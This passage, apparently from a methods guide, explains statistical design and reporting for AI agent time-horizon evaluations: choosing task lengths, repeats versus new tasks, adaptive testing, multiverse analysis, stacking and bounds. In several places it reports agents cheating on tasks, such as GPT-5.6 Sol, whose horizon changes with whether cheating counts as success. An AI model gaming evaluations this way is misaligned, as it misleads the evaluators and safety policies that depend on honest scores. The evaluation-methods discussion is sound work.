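This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a design that maximizes it is *KL-optimal*. According to *T-optimal designs for multi-factor polynomial regression models via a semidefinite relaxation method* (2018), statisticians use KL-optimality instead of the older T-optimality criterion when errors are not normally distributed. Pass/fail results do not have normally distributed errors.

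In the twelve-run example, curves with 50% horizons of 5.7 and 256 hours fit almost equally well. The table shows how many new runs are needed to favour the true curve by 20 to 1 on average, which requires a log-likelihood difference of ln 20, or 3.0. A range means the number depends on which curve is true.

| Task length | Success if the horizon is 5.7 hours | Success if it is 256 hours | Runs needed |
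|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.7% | 95.5% | 35 to 85 |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 90% | 90 to 120 |
| 1 hour | 85% | 85% | no practical number |
| 4 hours | 59% | 79% | about 30 |
| 16 hours | 26% | 71% | 7 |
| 64 hours | 8% | 61% | 3 to 5 |

Seven 16-hour runs give odds of 20 to 1 only on average, so a cautious evaluator would do more. Suppose the evaluator chooses the 256-hour curve if the agent passes most of the 16-hour tasks, and the 5.7-hour curve otherwise. Whichever curve is true, this rule picks it at least 90% of the time with nine separate tasks, each run once, and at least 95% of the time with fifteen.

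Estimating a horizon is harder than choosing between two curves, because the agent may follow neither curve. If it passed four of the nine tasks, the results would favour the 5.7-hour curve by less than 2 to 1, and the best estimate would stay at about 12 hours. The 95% profile interval would gain an upper limit, but that limit would be millions of hours. If the agent instead passed 13 of thirty 16-hour tasks, the interval would run from about 3.5 to 64 hours.

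These calculations assume that the logistic curve holds up to 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect newly built, longer tasks to continue the nearly straight relation between difficulty and log human time. If an agent on the 5.7-hour curve found 16-hour tasks no harder than 4-hour ones, it would pass 59% of them, and fifteen runs would favour the 256-hour curve by about 20 to 1 on average. The agent's horizon would be longer than 16 hours, since it would pass more than half of the tasks at that length, but the 256-hour figure would still be an extrapolation from the curve.

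When the rivals are different kinds of curve, such as a logistic and a Weibull, the evaluator also has to refit one to the results the other predicts. Otherwise the planned runs may show a disagreement that a small change in parameters would remove. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) describes a method of this kind that Atkinson and Fedorov published in 1975. The experimenter treats one model as true, with fixed parameter values, and looks for the design under which even the best-fitting version of its rival fits badly.

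This is circular, because the best design depends on which statistical model is true and on its parameter values, as *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* (2017) points out. An evaluator can calculate the number of runs needed under each rival model, as in the table, and plan for the larger number. A design that separates the rivals well may also estimate parameters poorly. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) shows that for nested linear models, T-optimal designs usually test too few distinct conditions to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. In the table, 64-hour tasks need the fewest runs, but a suite of only 64-hour tasks could not determine the slope.

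### New tasks or repeated runs

After choosing a task length, the evaluator has to decide whether to run many tasks once or a few tasks several times. Suppose there are T tasks of the same length with n runs each, and the average success rate is p. The variance of the observed pass rate follows in four steps:

1. One run has variance p(1 − p).
2. Two runs of the same task have covariance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between them. Runs of different tasks are independent.
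3. The number of passes on one task therefore has variance np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p).
4. Adding up T tasks and dividing by (Tn)² gives

variance = p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(Tn).

If ρ is 0, repeats are as good as new tasks. If ρ is 1, the agent always passes or always fails a given task, and repeats add no information. The table shows four ways to spend twelve runs when p is 0.5 and ρ is 0.7.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the pass rate |
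|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.43 |

With only three tasks, even unlimited repeats would not bring the standard error below 0.24.

The value of 0.7 is illustrative, but METR's results suggest it is realistic. Zhao's estimate of how often two runs both pass implies a correlation of about 0.78 (interval 0.61 to 0.88) for Claude Opus 4.6 at its 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected under independence, which also suggests a strong correlation. The expected figure is as high as 60% because many tasks are far easier or harder than those at an agent's horizon.

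New tasks cost more than repeats, because someone has to write them, test their scoring and time people on them. If preparing a task costs K times as much as one run, the number of runs per task that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

n = √(K(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With ρ at 0.7, the best number of runs per task is about three if K is 20. METR's original eight would be best if K were about 150, and the six it now uses would be best if K were about 84.

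Repeated runs are more useful than new tasks when the question is about particular tasks. AISI's ten attempts at one simulated network attack measured how reliably an agent completes that attack, and attempts on other networks would have measured something else. Repeated runs are also needed for questions about the hazard, which single runs cannot settle.

Repeated runs also help when an evaluator compares two setups on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel. METR made such a comparison when it moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It tested five AI systems on the original tasks with both, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. The estimated horizon for o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, but on the enlarged suite it was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

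### Matching the remedy to the trade-off

More runs help only if they distinguish between the explanations in doubt. The table lists the main trade-offs and the evidence that could resolve each one.

| Explanations that fit the same results | Evidence that would separate them | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A short horizon with a steep slope, or a long horizon with a shallow one | Longer tasks | Success beyond the new longest task |
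| A weak agent on easy tasks, or a strong agent on hard ones | Several agents on shared tasks | The overall level, which an offset common to all agents can still shift |
| A falling hazard within tasks, or a constant hazard that differs between tasks | Repeats in separate batches | Faults that affect several batches |
| A hazard that rises during a task, or difficulty that grows faster than human time | One task at several lengths, with repeats | Whether other tasks behave in the same way |
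| Errors in human times, or tasks that are unusually hard for agents | More human timings | Times for tasks that nobody completes |
| Real successes, or cheating and scoring errors | Hand-checked transcripts | Cheating that readers also miss |
| Lack of ability, or lack of effort | Stronger elicitation | How much ability remains hidden |

Zhao warns that even with separate batches, the results can be biased if evaluators reran some tasks because of how they turned out. They can avoid this by fixing the number of repeats before seeing any results. When running one task at several lengths, evaluators could also insert errors into the agent's work and see whether it recovers, which would help distinguish compounding mistakes from differences between tasks.

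Hand-checking is slow, but an item response model can help reviewers choose where to start. Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys by fitting each question's results twice, first assuming that an arbitrarily strong AI system would always match the key, then assuming that it never would. If the second fit is better, stronger systems' answers tend to differ from the key, so the key is worth checking by hand. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, although most of those labels came from an AI judge. Land and Bikel used results from many systems to check answer keys, so their method may work less well for choosing which agent transcripts to read.

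### Choosing each task from the results so far

An evaluator can also choose tasks one at a time, using each result to select the next. Educational testers call this *computerized adaptive testing*. It starts with an item response model fitted to other test-takers' results, so the difficulty b and slope a of each question are already known. The expected information from a question is

a²p(1 − p),

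where p is the success probability at the current estimate of ability. For a given slope, this is highest when p is 0.5, because a pass on a very easy question or a failure on a very hard one is no surprise. After each answer, the tester updates the ability estimate and picks the most informative remaining question.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied this method to AI systems in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They estimated each question's difficulty and slope from the results of 102 systems, then tested six others at many stages of training. To check the ability estimates, they used each system's performance on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures a similar capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 ranks, compared with 20.0 for the plain score on randomly chosen questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and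 9.1.

Part of this improvement came from the item response model, since using it with ten random questions already reduced the error to 14.1. Adaptive selection did more to reduce erratic changes in the estimate between successive stages of training. It also largely avoided mislabelled questions, which tend to have low slopes. An adaptive session of 100 questions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 under random selection.

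Testing can stop when the standard error is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring systems on a leaderboard. Reaching that point took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Several groups adapted these ideas to agents in 2026. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive task selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. They predicted each new agent's ability by adding separate estimates for its AI system and its software, both taken from other agents' results. For 30 held-out agents, this prediction, made before any runs, was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly selected tasks. By about 40 tasks, all the methods gave similar results. But *Agent Psychometrics* measured error against the ability that the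 same item response model estimated from the full benchmark, so the test could not show whether that model was wrong.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used a simpler rule and kept only tasks that earlier agents had passed in 30% to 70% of runs. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and the agents' rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks. Predicted scores were much less reliable. Across several selection methods, the best predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but only 65% when he left out all agents with the same software. A reduced benchmark may therefore be good enough for choosing between agents but still estimate each one's capability poorly.

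Adaptive methods also need enough earlier results. With results from only eight agents, *cua-speedrun* (2026) selected 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. A method based on item response theory had an average error of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for random selection balanced by difficulty. When no earlier results exist, an evaluator can use task descriptions instead, as *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) does with techniques from software testing.

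The strongest new agents are the hardest to test adaptively. Hofmann and colleagues' method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier system solved. A better system quickly reaches those questions, and their identical difficulty estimates give no basis for choosing which one to ask next. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the item response model with new results.

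### When the assumed curve is wrong

An adaptive design is best only if its statistical model is right. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that such designs can be particularly sensitive to misspecification because the evaluator uses the same model to choose which data to collect and to interpret them. If the model is wrong about which runs are informative, the evaluator may never collect the results that would reveal the error.

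The twelve-run example could mislead an evaluator in this way. If the cost of a run rises with the time the task takes a human, one-minute tasks look like the best choice. At most 85 of them are needed, which is less than an hour and a half of human work, compared with 112 hours for seven 16-hour tasks. Suppose the evaluator runs 60 one-minute tasks and the agent fails two. On the logistic curve, this result favours the 256-hour horizon over the 5.7-hour one by about 22 to 1. But if 3% of the tasks are broken, an agent with the 5.7-hour horizon would also be expected to fail two. The one-minute runs provide evidence about long tasks only through the assumed curve, whereas the 16-hour runs cost more but measure success at 16 hours directly.

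Adaptive selection can create a similar problem if it treats the slope as known. The most informative task is then always one near the current estimate of the horizon, so the evaluator ends up with many tasks of almost the same length and can't tell from them whether the assumed slope was right.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compares adaptive and random selection on data simulated from a quadratic curve. When the analysis also assumed a quadratic, adaptive selection reduced prediction error faster, though both methods eventually reached the same error. When the analysis assumed a straight line, adaptive selection gave worse predictions than random selection.

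Researchers have proposed ways of designing experiments that are less likely to mislead when the model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) uses separate measures for how efficiently an experiment provides information, how well its results hold up when the model is somewhat wrong, and how well it would expose the model's failures. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes the rule for updating beliefs, both when choosing experiments and when interpreting their results.

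A simpler safeguard is to reserve some runs for tasks chosen at random within each range of lengths. With thirty new runs, an evaluator might use twenty on 16-hour tasks and spread the other ten across tasks of 30 minutes to 30 hours. If the ten results do not match the fitted curve, the evaluator should question its shape before choosing more runs based on it. Ten runs will catch only large errors, so larger evaluations should reserve more. The evaluator should also label these runs in the data, because the pass rate on adaptively chosen tasks tends towards 50% for both weak and strong agents.

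## Reporting an estimate together with its assumptions

Even well-chosen runs usually leave more than one explanation standing. The published estimate then depends partly on the results and partly on the analyst's choices, and readers need to be able to tell them apart. A report should therefore give:

- the results at each task length and the scoring rule, including how it treats cheating
- the equations, with every value that the analyst fixed and every prior
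- the shortest and longest tasks, and how many tasks are close to the estimate
- the other statistical models that the analyst tried, their answers, and the reason for rejecting any of them
- examples of parameter values that trade off, such as a short horizon with a steep slope and a long one with a shallow slope
- the range of answers across everything the analyst still considers acceptable.

The analyst needs a rule for which curves are acceptable, ideally one chosen before seeing the results. For example, the analyst might keep every curve that has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the best and predicts left-out tasks about as well as the others.

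Fixed values belong on the list because a single one can affect the estimate more than all the data. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR cites AI Futures' forecast of the first automated coder. One parameter in that forecast sets how sharply horizon growth accelerates. There is little data on it, and changing it can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050.

### A specimen report

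A one-line report on the twelve-run example might read:

> The agent has a 50% time horizon of 12.4 hours.

That value fits best, but a reader couldn't tell from it that 256 hours fits almost as well. The longer version below assumes that reviewers have read all twelve transcripts, and it also includes Weibull and Cauchy curves fitted to the same results.

> We ran the agent once on each of twelve tasks. It passed 4 of 4 tasks that take people 15 minutes, 3 of 4 that take 1 hour and 3 of 4 that take 4 hours. Reviewers read every transcript and found no cheating. We fitted a logistic curve with no priors or fixed parameters. The best fit has a 50% horizon of 12.4 hours and a slope of 0.50 per doubling. A horizon of 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.70 fits almost as well, and so does one of 256 hours with a slope of 0.22. The 95% interval for the horizon starts at 1.7 hours and has no upper limit.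 Weibull and Cauchy curves give horizons of 11.2 and 9.6 hours, also with no upper limit. We tested no task longer than 4 hours and treated the human times as exact. If any of these curves is right, the horizon is probably above 1 hour, but we cannot tell whether it is above 8 hours.

### Tables of alternatives

The simplest way to present several statistical models is a table with one row for each.

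| Curve | Best-fitting 50% horizon | 95% interval | Probability of the twelve results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.4 hours | 1.7 hours to no limit | 11.5% |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.9 hours to no limit | 11.4% |
| Cauchy | 9.6 hours | 1.8 hours to no limit | 10.2% |

The three estimates in this table happen to be within 30% of each other, but each is the peak of a nearly flat likelihood. Without the third column, the horizon would misleadingly seem to be known to within a few hours.

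A plain list also treats weak models and strong ones alike, and it can count one assumption several times. METR's March 2026 post compares its usual curve with eleven alternatives, and five of the twelve fits are versions of the logistic curve. If most of the twelve agree, it may only be because many of them share a shape. METR also published each fit's error on task families left out of the fitting, which readers can use to give less weight to the fits that predict badly.

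### Multiverse analysis

An analyst makes several choices whose effects can combine, so a *multiverse analysis* repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination of choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed the method and applied it to a psychology study of 275 women, which had reported that the link between fertility and religiosity depended on whether a woman was single (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed other reasonable ways to define fertility and relationship status and to exclude participants, which gave 120 versions of the data, and only 7 of these produced a significant result.

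A multiverse can also show which choices affect the results most. In a second study, the results depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who chose "dating or involved with only one partner". A clearer question would have made that choice unnecessary.

METR's March post contains enough estimates for a small multiverse analysis of Claude Opus 4.6. The analysis combines four curves with two sets of tasks, and with human times either as recorded or corrected by SIMEX. The table gives the range of 50% horizons across the four curves.

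| | Recorded human times | Corrected human times |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 8.4 to 12.0 hours | 6.8 to 7.9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 5.8 to 7.5 hours | 5.2 to 5.6 hours |

Leaving out the public tasks and correcting the times lowers METR's usual estimate by 56%, from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. This reduction is larger than the difference between the curves in any one cell.

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against taking such tables too seriously. (Gelman also co-wrote the 2016 paper.) One danger is an "illusion of probability", in which readers mistake the most common result for the most likely one. Twelve of the sixteen estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are below 8 hours, but this doesn't mean the true horizon has a 75% chance of being below 8 hours. Adding more versions of the SIMEX correction would change the count without adding any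 evidence.

The combinations also have to estimate the same quantity. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizons of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours measure different things, because only the second counts cheating as success. Including both in one multiverse analysis would exaggerate the uncertainty about either.

Analysts can also disagree about which choices are reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups who ran analyses of this kind on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One found only a small association with well-being, and the other found a substantial negative one for girls who used social media. Rohrer and colleagues still recommend the multiverse as a way to criticize an analysis and to think about what else the analyst could have done. For AI evaluations, it is therefore most useful for finding which choice to investigate with more data.

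### Averaging and stacking

An analyst who wants a single answer can average the models. Bayesian model averaging weights each one by its probability given the data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call this flawed when none of the candidates is the process that produced the data. They recommend *stacking*, which chooses weights that add up to 1 and maximize

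sum over results of log(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …),

where P₁ is the probability that model 1 gives to a result after fitting all the others, and w₁ is its weight. Stacking therefore rewards a mixture for predicting well, whether or not any of its parts is true.

If the candidates for the twelve runs are the two logistic curves with horizons of 5.7 and 256 hours, and their parameters are held fixed, stacking gives them weights of 54% and 46%. The averaged curve predicts 68% success on 4-hour tasks, a sensible compromise between the two curves' predictions of 59% and 79%, and falls to 50% at about 12.7 hours.

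But at 12.7 hours, one curve predicts 31% success and the other 72%. On ten new tasks of that length, the agent should pass about three if the first curve is right and about seven if the second is. The average suggests five, which neither curve predicts. A report that gave only the averaged horizon would hide this disagreement. The twelve runs can't settle it, and neither can the weights, because they depend only on results for tasks of up to 4 hours.

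A mixture of models can also fail when two explanations are true at once. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes that weighted averages cannot reproduce some kinds of data, such as data generated by adding two sources of variation. Errors in human times and differences in task difficulty add in this way, so averaging a model that includes only the errors with one that includes only the differences is not the same as fitting a model with both.

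Stacking is useful for predicting the next result on tasks like those already tested. If an analyst uses it to estimate a horizon, the report should give each component model's horizon and weight next to the average.

### Bounds that assume less

The economist Charles Manski takes the opposite approach, known as *partial identification*. The analyst starts with the weakest assumptions, reports the range of answers they allow, and then shows how each further assumption narrows that range. Manski's reason is what he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the stronger an analyst's assumptions are, the less believable the conclusions become. The 30% to 70% range for the agent that cheated in four of its ten runs was a bound of this kind.

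For the twelve runs, an analyst could begin by assuming only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer. If the horizon were below 15 minutes, the success rate would be at most 50% at all three lengths, and the chance of ten or more passes in twelve would be at most 1.9%. That is low enough to rule out a horizon below 15 minutes. A horizon between 15 minutes and 1 hour is still possible, because an agent with a 50% chance of passing each of the eight runs on longer tasks would pass at least six of them 14% of the time.

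| Assumptions about the success curve | 95% interval for the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Success never rises with task length | 15 minutes to no limit |
| The curve is also logistic | 1.7 hours to no limit |
| The slope is also 0.7 per doubling | 1.7 to 50 hours |

As the table shows, assuming a logistic curve raises the lower limit from 15 minutes to 1.7 hours, and fixing the slope gives the upper limit.

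People often object that bounds like those in the top row are too wide to use. *Lure of Incredible Certitude* examines the reasons economists give for reporting precise figures anyway, and concludes that the practice has appeal in limited contexts at most. All three rows, including the bounds, depend on the tasks being a fair sample and the runs being independent. But a reader who distrusts the fixed slope can use the result one row up, which doesn't rely on it.

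### Four published examples

METR's January note, written for general readers, is strongest on what a horizon covers. It explains that a horizon measures the human labour an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone, and that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. According to METR, error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and comparisons between systems are slightly more precise. METR still sees little point in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The note describes the logistic curve in words but gives no results from alternative curves.

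The March post gives the equations and weights, and a table that pairs each source of uncertainty with the rough size of its effect. It also lists changes that made less than a 10% difference, such as leaving out the set of very short tasks, and others that METR had not tried, such as accounting for people who failed to complete a task. Its main omission is the joint uncertainty in the horizon and the slope. It also gives no intervals for the horizons corrected for errors in human times.

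Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons. One of their plots shows each system's predicted success at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The predictions for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together for every system, so even readers who don't know the models' equations can see the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

Leaderboards have a similar problem, because a list of ranks makes small differences look settled. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, calculated *rank intervals* for 5,055 AI systems that had answered the same 858 questions. Their model gives each system three abilities, which they interpret as quantitative reasoning, everyday common sense and resistance to misconceptions. For each ability, the method works as follows:

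1. Estimate the difference between every pair of systems, and its standard error.
2. Use a bootstrap to find a cut-off large enough to allow for all of these comparisons at once.
3. Count the systems that are clearly better than a given one, and those that are clearly worse.

If 2 systems are clearly better than a given system and 4,900 are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 155. For each of the three abilities, the rank intervals of the five highest-scoring systems all included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of positions. Huang and Gu concluded that the data do not support a decisive ranking of the leading systems.

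Huang and Gu's intervals are cautious. In simulations, intervals meant to cover every true rank at once 95% of the time did so 100% of the time, so some systems may be easier to separate than the intervals indicate. But Huang and Gu computed all the intervals assuming exactly three abilities. They chose three because the results were stable and easy to interpret, and they do not show how the ranks would change with two or four.

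### Reporting against a decision threshold

Many readers need to know only whether an estimate is above or below some threshold. In that case, the report should state whether the decision would change under any of the acceptable assumptions.

METR gives one such threshold in its January note, where it writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the twelve-run example, the agent passed all four 15-minute tasks, but logistic curves that predict 90% and 99% success at that length both fit almost as well as the best one. The runs therefore don't settle whether to delegate 15-minute tasks that need 98% reliability. The agent would have to pass 149 different 15-minute tasks in a row to show, from tasks of that length alone and with 95% confidence, that its success rate is above 98%.

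Suppose a safety policy requires extra safeguards once an agent's 50% horizon reaches 8 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's usual analysis puts the horizon above the threshold with all four curves. Correcting the human times or leaving out the public tasks puts it below with all four. A useful report would state that the decision depends on the choice of analysis, and that more human timings and more unpublished tasks like those in RE-Bench could settle it. If the threshold were 4 hours, all sixteen estimates would lead to extra safeguards, although the true horizon could still be below 4 hours because of sampling error.

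The policy also has to specify what happens when the estimates don't settle the decision. The safeguards would apply to Claude Opus 4.6 if the developer must show that its horizon is below 8 hours to avoid them, but not if someone must first show that it is above 8 hours. The policy should also specify the scoring rule, because GPT-5.6 Sol would be below a 100-hour threshold if cheating counts as failure and above it if cheating counts as success.

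### Questions for a reader who has only the report

- *What counted as a pass?* Look for the treatment of cheating, and for whether anyone read the transcripts.
- *How many tasks were near the estimated horizon, and how long was the longest?* An upper limit far beyond the longest task comes mainly from the assumed curve.
- *How steep is the curve?* If it is logistic and the report gives both horizons, β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon). For Claude Opus 4.6, horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes give a β of 0.59. The predicted success rate on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite, is then still 37%.
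- *Which values did the analyst fix, and does the interval allow for other values?*
- *Did the analyst try other statistical models?* If the report mentions only one, the true uncertainty is probably larger than its interval.
- *Did anyone choose tasks or repeat runs because of earlier results?*
- *Would any acceptable answer change the decision that depends on the estimate?* If the report doesn't say, ask the evaluators for the results at each task length, which are often enough to check.
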